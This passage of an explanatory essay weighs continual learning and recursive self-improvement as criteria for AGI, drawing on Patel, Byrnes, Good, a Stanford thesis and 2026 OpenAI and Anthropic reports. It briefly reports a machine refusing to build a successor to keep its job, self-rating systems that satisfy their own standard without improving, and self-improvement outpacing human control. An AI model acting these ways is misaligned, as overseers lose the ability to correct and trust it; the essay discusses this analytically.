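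Sam Altman also associates AGI with continuous learning, which he said GPT-5 lacked when OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI's Charter doesn't require continuous learning. His remark and the Charter agree only if a system has to learn continuously to meet the Charter's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known defender of that claim. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that June. That December he described AGI as, say, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By that standard, AGI requires whatever most jobs require. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence,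 agreed with Patel about the problem on Patel's podcast later in 2025.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists continual learning as one of six problems that researchers must solve before AGI is possible. The others are hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

### The argument in four premises

Put together from these essays, the argument for necessity runs like this:

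1. General intelligence includes coping with situations for which nobody prepared the system.
2. Many of those situations depend on knowledge that is local, tacit or changing.
3. Coping with them requires building on experience.
4. A system with fixed weights can't build on its experience.

It follows that a system with fixed weights isn't generally intelligent.

The argument depends on the word "many", because if only a few unfamiliar situations required such knowledge, a system could fail in all of them and still be general, since no person copes with everything either. Only the fourth premise is about weights, so if it is false because notes or a long context window can do the same job, AGI may still need continual learning but won't need weights that change.

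Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, apart from people who define AGI by work alone. The other three are all in dispute.

### Work that nobody can train for in advance

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* illustrates the second premise with a dinner conversation he had with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her recent work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. But the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, so the model might be useless in another lab, and the next small task in her own lab would need another round of training. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training procedure for every small part of their jobs.

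Developers build such procedures for common skills, like navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a developer that expects its models to learn on the job in three years can still earn a good deal from trained skills until then. It can also train a skill once and sell it to every customer. Patel grants this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how many of the skills in a job are specific to one company.

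Patel conceded more in 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which accepts that many tasks of analysts, accountants and software engineers are common enough for developers to train models on them in advance, however inefficiently. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model's training cost can be spread over billions of sessions. The essay says that how much white-collar work lies outside such training is therefore a question about jobs rather than about AI. Patel guesses that software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

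The rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index support the concession, since none of its freelance projects requires a model to retain information from earlier clients. But each project comes with a written brief, so the gains show only what training in advance can achieve when someone has already written down the local knowledge.

For some work, there is little training data. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the examples of psychotherapy, where almost all sessions go unrecorded for privacy, and of business and government deals negotiated in private. A trainee therapist manages with a few teachers and her own patients. The second premise seems true of jobs like hers and of parts of most other jobs, but the share of work it covers is unknown, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic and Patel could only guess at it. Bricken told Patel that even if AI progress stalled, developers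 could collect enough data on each kind of white-collar work to automate it within five years. Patel replied with his figure of less than a quarter.

### Learning or recombining

The third premise is that coping with local or changing situations requires building on experience. Patel supports this with evidence from his own business, where he spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. The models' first attempts were often respectable but did not improve, whereas his human editors got better by noticing small things about his audience and taste.

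Patel thinks users teach language models the way a saxophone teacher would if each student got only one attempt. When a student made a mistake, the teacher would send her away, write down what went wrong and give the instructions to the next student, who would try to play Charlie Parker by following them. No student would ever play well, however good the instructions became.

A competitive game shows why one good performance isn't enough. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after learning from human games and then playing against itself for 60,000 years of game time. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares this with an absurdly diligent human who plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35:

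35 × 16/24 ≈ 23 years

60,000 / 23 ≈ 2,600

So the person learns at least 2,600 times as fast, even without counting the human games that AlphaStar studied first. The essay argues that AlphaStar might win a best-of-five match, but that a professional would win a best-of-100 match over a month, because he would find its weaknesses and it would not adapt. Some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off for this reason, since each region has only 200 players in the league and they kept meeting it. Their suspicion is anecdotal, and AlphaStar is a narrow program from 2019. The comparison is still useful, because most jobs are more like the longer match.

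However, many tasks that seem to need learning may not. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concedes this about some coding tasks, even though his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) defends the importance of continual learning. These tasks take a skilled person eight hours, partly because the person has to get to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes suggests imagining someone who has read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night. That person could do the tasks by combining things they already knew, just as anyone can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits without learning a new concept.

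Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a related reply to Patel in June 2025. He thought models struggled with most useful tasks for reasons other than learning, mainly because they were poor agents or got confused. He accepted that Patel's podcast work might be an exception. If he was right, models could get much better at work without continual learning, and the scores on freelance projects suggest that they have. The third premise is therefore too strong for unfamiliar tasks in general. It is more plausible for work that depends on one person's taste or on an opponent who adapts, because a model can't get the answer from what it read earlier.

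### What a system can learn with fixed weights

Patel himself describes a model with fixed weights that learns within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the new version. After about four paragraphs its suggestions become good, but it loses this understanding when the session ends. The fourth premise must therefore be about building on experience over weeks or years. The obvious reply is that the session could be made longer, or what the model has learned could be written down.

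*Prosaic Continual Learning* works this reply out. After each task the model writes two things. It records a few short memories, such as that a company wants messages in German, and these stay in the context window permanently. It also writes detailed documentation, which it can look up when necessary. Suppose that the window holds a million tokens, that a task needs half of it, and that the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each:

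(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the memories, compresses them and carries on. With 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the space would last 500 days.

The essay says that this doesn't work well yet. To write a useful memory, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and how the copy will react to the note. Developers could train this skill by rewarding a model for how well later copies perform with its notes, with a penalty for length, but the essay only sketches this idea and doesn't test it. In 2026 its writer nevertheless stopped regarding continual learning as a real obstacle to AI capabilities in the near future, a clear shift in the opposite direction from Patel's pessimism.

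Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has expressed a similar view. Transformer quotes him in August 2025 as saying there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". He later suggested on Patel's podcast that longer context windows might be enough. Byrnes understands him to mean that this could apply even to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for a large population of extremely capable AI systems.

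Byrnes replies that longer contexts address the loss of information, but the harder problem is building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. If a real country of geniuses were sealed in a datacentre for a century, with a virtual world to live in, he expects that they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks that a population of language models with fixed weights would produce nothing comparable, however long their context windows.

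His reason is that a language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layers below it have computed about the current token and earlier ones. It can use the results of higher layers only through tokens the model has already written, which start again at the bottom layer. Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context window. The textbook explains each idea in terms of others that the model doesn't know either.

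Suppose a model has three layers, and each can add one new concept to those below it. The book introduces matrices, then matrix multiplication, then inverses, then eigenvectors, so the top layer gets only as far as inverses. The model could write a note about inverses, but on the next pass the bottom layer could not process the note any better than the book. A human student doesn't have this problem, because her brain changes as she reads, and after a few weeks the early chapters are easy.

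A commenter on the essay answers that the model can write a better note, in terms that its weights already handle. For example, the note could describe an eigenvector as a direction that a transformation stretches or shrinks without turning. The model stores its internal processing of that sentence while the sentence stays in the context, and can use it when processing later tokens, much as it uses its weights. Byrnes replies that good textbooks already contain such sentences and that understanding a subject takes more than one. The commenter accepts that current models are bad at finding the explanations that suit them, but thinks that training with rewards could teach a model to do so.

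Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. His argument is strongest for a whole new field, where hundreds of unfamiliar ideas depend on one another, and weak for most of the local knowledge in an ordinary office. A new approval limit or a client's dislike of exclamation marks involves no concept that the model lacks, so a note can convey it. Tacit skill falls in between. When Patel's coding assistant summarised a session to save space, it often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that, but probably no summary could convey an editor's feel for what is funny.

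The fourth premise is therefore false as a general statement, but it may be true of the deepest kind of learning. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his essay that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

### A difference of degree

Greenblatt has a different objection to the word "can't" in the fourth premise, which is that developers don't have to leave the weights fixed. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree that are getting smaller. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that companies hadn't made it easy to use. Cursor later began retraining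 its coding model every five hours, which gives his view some support, though engineers still had to repair the rewards.

A difference of degree can still decide whether a system can do a job. For example, a new copywriter might need three corrections to learn a client's tone, while a model might need 3,000. If the client sends 40 corrections a year, the model would take 75 years to learn the tone. Greenblatt answers that AI systems will make up for slow learning in other ways, such as setting themselves practice problems and sharing one lesson among many copies. This helps when somebody can generate more practice, which is easy for programming but hard for one client's taste.

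*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Counting pictures and sounds would raise the human total, but blind and deaf people receive fewer of them and are no less intelligent. Evolution may also have done some of the training, although the essay argues that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to store anything like a trained model's weights.

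Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scale to solve the problem of continual learning. Transformer quotes him as saying that if developers keep scaling their systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He denies that anyone has to invent a method for learning as people do, but not that AGI needs to learn that way.

Patel's 2026 essay contains a calculation against this, based on the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model. The law predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

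L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. When a developer divides its computing power between size and data in the best way, the two fractions are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would reduce A/N^α to zero. The data term could then double without raising the total loss, so the developer could manage with a smaller amount of data, D′:

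B/D′^β = 2B/D^β, which gives D′ = D / 2^(1/β)

With Chinchilla's β of about 0.28, 2^(1/β) is about 12. So even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 12 (the essay says roughly ten), while the gap is a factor of tens or hundreds of thousands.

The calculation is a good objection to the hope that bigger models will need as little training data as people do. But the law describes training, not directly how quickly a finished model learns within its context window. That ability has grown, judging by scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules aren't explained. Lambert could therefore be right about learning in use even if training continues to use data as inefficiently as it does now.

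### Who would have to invent it

If a new method is necessary, AI systems might find it instead of people. Some developers plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers work out how to learn efficiently. Patel compares this plan to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that developers wouldn't need to teach their models to make consultants' slides if they expected to have an automated researcher soon.

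The point about slides is weak, because consultants pay for slides now. Whether the plan is plausible depends on how much new learning AI research requires. Greenblatt expected AI systems to automate AI research fully before they could match the best human learners. The commenter who debated Byrnes agrees that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as a new branch of mathematics does, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts and many easy improvements remain. This argument answers Patel better than any general claim about intelligence, since a researcher who only recombines known ideas can still test a great many of them.

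People who agree that something important has yet to be invented disagree about how hard it will be to find, so they expect it at different times. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027* replied with 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the discovery. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. According to Transformer, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told people that continual learning was three to five big papers away.

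Patel also doubts that continual learning will come from a single discovery. He compares it with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since. In December 2025 he expected a company to release something called continual learning within a year, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He also expects that in 2030 models will have made great progress at continual learning but still won't be AGI. So he thinks it is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

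### Four hard cases

The following cases are all invented. Each separates things that normally go together in people.

A hypothetical retired judge has anterograde amnesia, so she keeps her old knowledge but forms no lasting new memories. She also can't improve at physical skills through practice, unlike real patients, who often can. She starts reading a contract dispute at nine and by eleven has found an argument that both sides missed, but by the next morning she has forgotten the case. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models with people who have this condition.

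Most people would call her generally intelligent based on that morning. Yet she lacks continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes as the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. If she qualifies as generally intelligent, forgetting alone can't disqualify a model, so the case counts against the claim about meaning. A defender of that claim could answer that her intelligence comes from decades of learning, but a frozen model's ability comes from learning too. The case supports the claim about work, because she could not preside over a three-week trial. Notes would help, but she would have no memory to check them against. Transformer makes the same comparison with the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body.

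A hypothetical housing office hires a different qualified caseworker each day, and each leaves perfect notes for the next. If "perfect" means only that the notes are complete and true, Patel's saxophone example applies, and the office may never get better at calming angry tenants. If it means that each newcomer performs as well as someone with years of experience, the office loses nothing from the turnover, but this definition already includes the assumption that notes can convey every skill.

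Human intuitions about such cases are also misleading, because people read slowly. At 1,000 words a day, a file reaches 250,000 words in a year of 250 working days. A newcomer reading 250 words a minute would need about 17 hours to finish it, which is longer than her shift. A model with a million-token window could read the whole file before the shift began. So an arrangement that would be hopeless for people could work for a model, at least for whatever words can express. In this case the learner is the office with its files, and no individual caseworker learns anything. Likewise, anyone who says an AI product learns from its notes is attributing the learning to the model and its files together.

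A tax helpline uses a model that retrains itself on its own conversations on the first of every month. No person picks the examples or adjusts the rewards. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* rejects a different practice, in which a developer collects successful coding sessions from its customers and trains its next model on them. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system that learns as people do must gather its own training data from new experience, and the helpline's model does this.

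A model retrained monthly can be out of date between retrainings. If the tax rules change on the third, it gives the old answer for four weeks. But the monthly interval is arbitrary, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that as it shrinks to a day or an hour, periodic retraining becomes impossible to tell from continual learning. How short the interval needs to be depends on how fast the work changes, and a month would be fine for advice on medieval Latin. People also seem to store new experience quickly and work it into long-term memory over days, so a model that kept notes during the month and was retrained at the end would imitate human learning fairly well.

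The quality of the retraining is a more serious problem. One helpline's conversations are very little data for training a large model, so a system that needs many examples to learn would fail however often it retrained. Retraining would also have to update outdated knowledge without erasing what is still correct.

**The system with a perfect forecast.** In a fourth hypothetical case, the makers know every task their system will meet in the next fifty years and build in the answers. The system outperforms people in every occupation for those fifty years without learning anything, so it would easily meet the Charter's definition. It would score zero on Chollet's measure, because none of its tasks requires anything beyond what it started with. This is a counterexample to the claim that work always requires continual learning, but it depends on a complete forecast of future tasks, which nobody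 has.

Training on most of what people have written gives a model a small part of such a forecast. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* applies to LLMs psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. Its writer once thought human-level results on the SAT, an American university admission test, would mean AGI. Models then did very well on the SAT but remained mediocre at many other things.

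If an event departs from the forecast, the system cannot respond. The judge would respond well, provided the matter ended by the evening. She is the better example of general intelligence, although the system is the better employee. This suggests that general intelligence requires learning within a task, while many jobs require a worker to keep what she learns or to have known it from the start. Fifty years of excellent work would not show whether the system could learn, because a rival that could learn but never needed to would have the same record. Telling them apart would require giving both a task that their makers had not foreseen.

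## Self-improvement as a criterion

The self-improvement criterion requires a system to be able to raise its own abilities, or design a better successor, without human direction. Developers can't build the successor's design into the system in advance, because if they already had that design, they would use it. A system that designs a better successor therefore has to do something its developers had not done.

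### From the Dartmouth proposal to Good

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlines a study of how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans "and improve themselves". Self-improvement is the fifth of its seven topics. The proposal states that a truly intelligent machine will probably carry out activities best described as self-improvement. The word "probably" makes this a prediction about intelligent machines rather than a definition. The proposal adds that some existing schemes for self-improvement deserve further study, but it describes none of them and does not specify whether the machine would change its knowledge, its program or its hardware.

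In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

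Good defines his machine by its ability, and self-improvement follows from that ability. The machine would qualify as soon as it was switched on, even if nobody ever asked it to design anything. Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its own job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His argument therefore covers both a machine that builds a successor and one that changes itself.

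Machines that "could design even better machines" would produce an explosion only if the gains from each redesign did not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20, although every machine is better than its designer. If each redesign instead adds 10% more than the one before, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Good gave no reason to expect unlimited growth. A better designer also faces a harder problem, since earlier designers have already made the easy improvements.

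Good did not think that human-level machines would matter much in themselves. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. Until then, he expected people and machines working very closely together to produce the best intellectual work, with the machine doing routine calculation and the person supplying the imagination.

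### Two assumptions and three properties

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, March 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, gives a much more detailed definition. Once created, such a system can "autonomously and continually improve itself better than its human creators can improve it". Yang uses two assumptions to limit the definition to one class of systems, and requires those systems to have three properties. For each condition, the table gives an example that fails it.

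| Condition | Requirement | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | It consists of neural networks, with its knowledge in their weights | A tax program whose rules programmers wrote by hand |
| Assumption 2 | An expensive pretraining phase creates it | AERA, whose agents start from a small amount of code |
| Property 1 | After pretraining, it keeps adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting | The law firm's model, even with good notes in external memory |
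| Property 2 | It generates its own training data and keeps improving beyond what existing human data allow | A model that learns from text written by a stronger model |
| Property 3 | It decides for itself which learning algorithm to use | A program that searches for the best network within a set of designs chosen by people |

The assumptions make the properties precise, since a system without weights can't store new knowledge in them. They also make the definition unsuitable as a general test. It excludes AERA for lacking an expensive pretraining phase, so it can't be used to judge whether AERA's developers are right to claim recursive self-improvement. Property 1 also rules out external memory, however well it works. Yang prefers weights partly because a system that retrieves documents can use only as many as fit in its context window.

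One of the thesis's own experiments fails Property 2. GPT-4 rewrote a small collection of documents into a much larger and more varied one, and a smaller model then learned the material from it. This showed that a model can learn from a small source, but a stronger model helped it. A later experiment ruled out such help by training a model to write new documents from related ones in its own training data, then using the new documents for pretraining. On question-answering tests, a model with three billion parameters got about 43% of the gain that 20 times as much original data would have brought, and one with six billion got about 58%. This is learning from self-generated data, but people designed the procedure, so the system still lacks Property 3.

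For Property 3, Yang and his co-authors had language models propose research ideas. Software ran the experiments, and the results guided the next proposals. One task was to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and the other was to train a 124-million-parameter model faster. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding improvements on both tasks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon levelled off. Both were improving much smaller models, not themselves. The researchers also tried to train an idea generator by rewarding it when its ideas worked. The average reward rose, but the best reward did not. This result is discouraging for recursive self-improvement, because a better generator should eventually produce better ideas.

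The one-sentence definition and the three properties don't quite match. None of the properties compares the system with its human creators. A system could have all three and improve itself by 1% a year while its developers could have improved it by 30%. The properties also don't require each gain to make the next one easier, so a system could have them without recursive self-improvement.

### Learning and redesign

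Learning and building a more able system can each occur without the other. A child learns thousands of words without redesigning her brain or building anything more able than herself. A model may write much of the code for training a more able successor while its own weights stay fixed, and remember nothing of the work afterwards.

In *Who Improves the Robot?*, an October 2026 survey, Zhou, Yang and colleagues separate continual learning from self-improvement by dividing a robot into two parts. The task-execution system consists of the weights and harness that the robot uses to act, and the improvement procedure changes that system. In a laundry robot, the task-execution system folds shirts, while the improvement procedure picks the recordings to train on, runs the training and decides which changes to keep. Continual learning changes the task-execution system but leaves the improvement procedure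 as its designers made it. When Cursor's engineers repaired the rewards for their coding model, they were changing its improvement procedure by hand.

The survey compares continual learning with two other lines of research. Automated machine learning is software that searches for the best model and training settings for a given problem.

| | Changes what performs the task | Carries its changes forward | Changes how it improves | Shows recursive gain |
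|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Automated machine learning | Yes | No | In part | No |
| General frameworks for recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhou and colleagues define recursive gain by a controlled comparison. Testers start two copies of a robot from the same state, with the same experience and the same budget. One copy improves by the old procedure, Φₖ₋₁, and the other by the revised procedure, Φₖ. An independent evaluator then scores both, with tasks that the robot's improvement procedure cannot read, train on or change. If J is the score and S the shared starting point, the revised procedure shows recursive gain when

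J(Φₖ applied to S) > J(Φₖ₋₁ applied to S)

The gain must also hold across different tasks. Suppose a robot has already improved from 50% to 60%. Its old improvement procedure would now take it to 63%, and the revised procedure takes it to 66%. This is a recursive gain, even though six points is less than the ten it gained before. A system can therefore get better at improving itself while its progress slows, so Good's intelligence explosion would require considerably more than recursive gain.

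Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature that had shown recursive gain from physical experience. Many studies don't test for it. Eureka, for example, writes reward code for training robots on 29 tasks, but the evaluation tested each piece of code only on the task it was written for. Recursive gain is also hard to achieve in robots because trials are slow, noisy and sometimes irreversible. Software can repeat a trial easily, so the absence of recursive gain in robots is weak evidence about language models. They add, however, that few systems of any kind update their own improvement procedure, and that fewer still show recursive gain from doing so.

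The child doesn't fit neatly into this division. When she learns to read, or discovers that testing herself works better than rereading, she changes how she will learn from then on. People can change the methods they use to improve, though they can't yet redesign the brain that carries them out.

### Recursive AI and Replacement AI

*A Definition of AGI* leaves self-improvement out of its definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for an AI that can conduct all of AI research and development without human input and so create markedly more advanced systems. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI.

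An AGI defined as matching a well-educated adult would not have to be Recursive AI, because few such adults could design a better language model. Recursive AI could also come before AGI. AI research consists largely of code, mathematics and text, so a system might do all of it and still lack abilities that AGI requires, such as following a film or recognising a voice.

Replacement AI is a stricter standard than the one in OpenAI's Charter. Hendrycks and his co-authors separate AGI from economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to the reported $100 billion threshold in the AGI clause, but not to the Charter's standard, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most jobs.

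If these concepts have separate names, the arrival of AGI does not imply mass unemployment or a sudden acceleration in AI research. OpenAI's emphasis has been moving towards self-improvement. Willison (2026) remarked of recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI", when OpenAI published two pieces about it on the same day in September 2026.

### What it is that improves

The sentence "AI is improving itself" can refer to a model, a line of models or a company. Suppose one version of Claude writes training code, Anthropic's staff review it, and the next version is more capable. The first version has not improved, since its weights are unchanged. The line of models has improved, but with human help. The company has improved itself, using its own staff, computers and products.

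If a company counts as the system, the criterion is far too easy to meet. Chip makers have long used computers to design chips for better computers, and nobody calls a chip maker an AGI. The definition by Zhou and colleagues draws a more useful boundary. Outside machinery, such as a training server, is part of the system if the improvement procedure calls on it and it writes to what the system retains. People are not part of the system and may not write to its weights, harness or improvement procedure. By this rule, a line of models and its data centres could together count as a self-improving system, but only once the staff no longer wrote or edited any part of it.

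The company is nevertheless the right unit of analysis for some questions. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of its possible cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A rule that restricts one model may therefore do little to slow the company that builds it.

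As long as people remain in the process, they limit its speed. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code then became the bottleneck. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

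Here p is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If writing code took half the time of a research project and AI now does it ten times as fast, the project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. AI can therefore write a large share of the code and still speed up research only modestly, until it also takes over reviewing, choosing experiments and interpreting results.

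### AI research by AI in 2026

Public tests can show whether a model has some of the skills that research requires. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding one, though, because somebody has already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer. Anthropic accepts that public tests can't reveal how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

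OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

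An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who leaves four agents running all day logs four agent-workdays, even if three of the agents fail. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents needed more steering as tasks got more complex, so tasks of several days probably required even more. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided when to pause. In July, for example, OpenAI stopped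 some of its training after a security incident.

An intern in this sense is far from Recursive AI, and so is OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes this researcher as working under human supervision, whereas in 2025 its leaders spoke of a fully autonomous one. The word "intern" is also generous because OpenAI's definition doesn't require the system to become a better researcher over time, as a good human intern does over a summer. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, but companies hire human interns partly for what they will be able to do later.

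Anthropic published a different measure later that month. Its own models rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The robot survey includes an independent evaluator to avoid this kind of self-rating, because a system that judges its own changes may learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. Model ratings can still show a trend if the method stays the same, and this rise is large. However, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI.

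Outside researchers were less impressed. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had agents answer two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the authors may be especially strict about their own questions. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's account, in which agents are good at carrying out work and people judge its value. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loops in AI research were too weak to sustain themselves. Their conclusion puts AI research closer to the series in the earlier example where each gain is smaller than the last.

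This evidence does not rule out recursive self-improvement in later systems, since the measures were rising quickly. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress may stall. It may continue with people in charge, so that a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more, or AI may take over its own development completely. Anthropic says it is in the second scenario, which is close to the partnership Good expected before the ultraintelligent machine arrived.

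### How good a criterion it is

If general intelligence required the ability to redesign one's own brain or build a more able successor, no human would have it, yet most definitions of AGI take people as their example of general intelligence. Nobody has ever redesigned a human brain or built a successor more able than people in general. Humanity as a whole has improved its own abilities through writing, schools and laboratories, but a definition that only a civilisation can meet is of little use for judging a single system.

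A weaker criterion requires only that a system can improve its own abilities. People meet it when they practise the piano alone, but so do narrow programs such as AlphaStar, which improved by playing against itself. The strong form doesn't guarantee generality either. A system might be excellent at AI research and hopeless at comforting a child or planning a wedding. It might soon build a general successor, but then the successor would be the AGI, not the system that built it.

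The criterion also mixes ability with access. A model that could design its successor can't build one without computers, data and permission to use them. If its developer switched off the data centre, the model would stop improving itself but would be no less intelligent. A definition of AGI should therefore be based on what a system could do with a stated amount of computing power, not on what its owners allow it to do.

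These are good reasons to keep self-improvement out of the definition of AGI, but it still deserves just as much attention. A machine that takes over AI research could affect more than that profession, because it could change how quickly every other ability arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the growth of AI's consequential capabilities with the growth of people's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. Recursive self-improvement would speed up the growth in capabilities, with no guarantee that control would keep up. They caution that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have started with a margin. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough to call for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details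 how AI is accelerating its own work*, he did so the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern.

A test of recursive self-improvement could follow the one-sentence definition in Yang's thesis. An independent evaluator would give an AI system and a team of human researchers the same starting model, computing budget and six-month deadline, then compare the models they produced. The evaluator could then give the AI system's new model and the original system identical copies of a fresh starting model and compare how much each improved it. Beating the human team would show that the original system was the better developer, but only a win by its new model in the second round would be evidence of recursive self-improvement.

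## GPT-6 Astra judged by the rival definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within four days two well-known executives had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Astra is a good case for testing the definitions because outsiders have evaluated it in several ways and people who agree about the results still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

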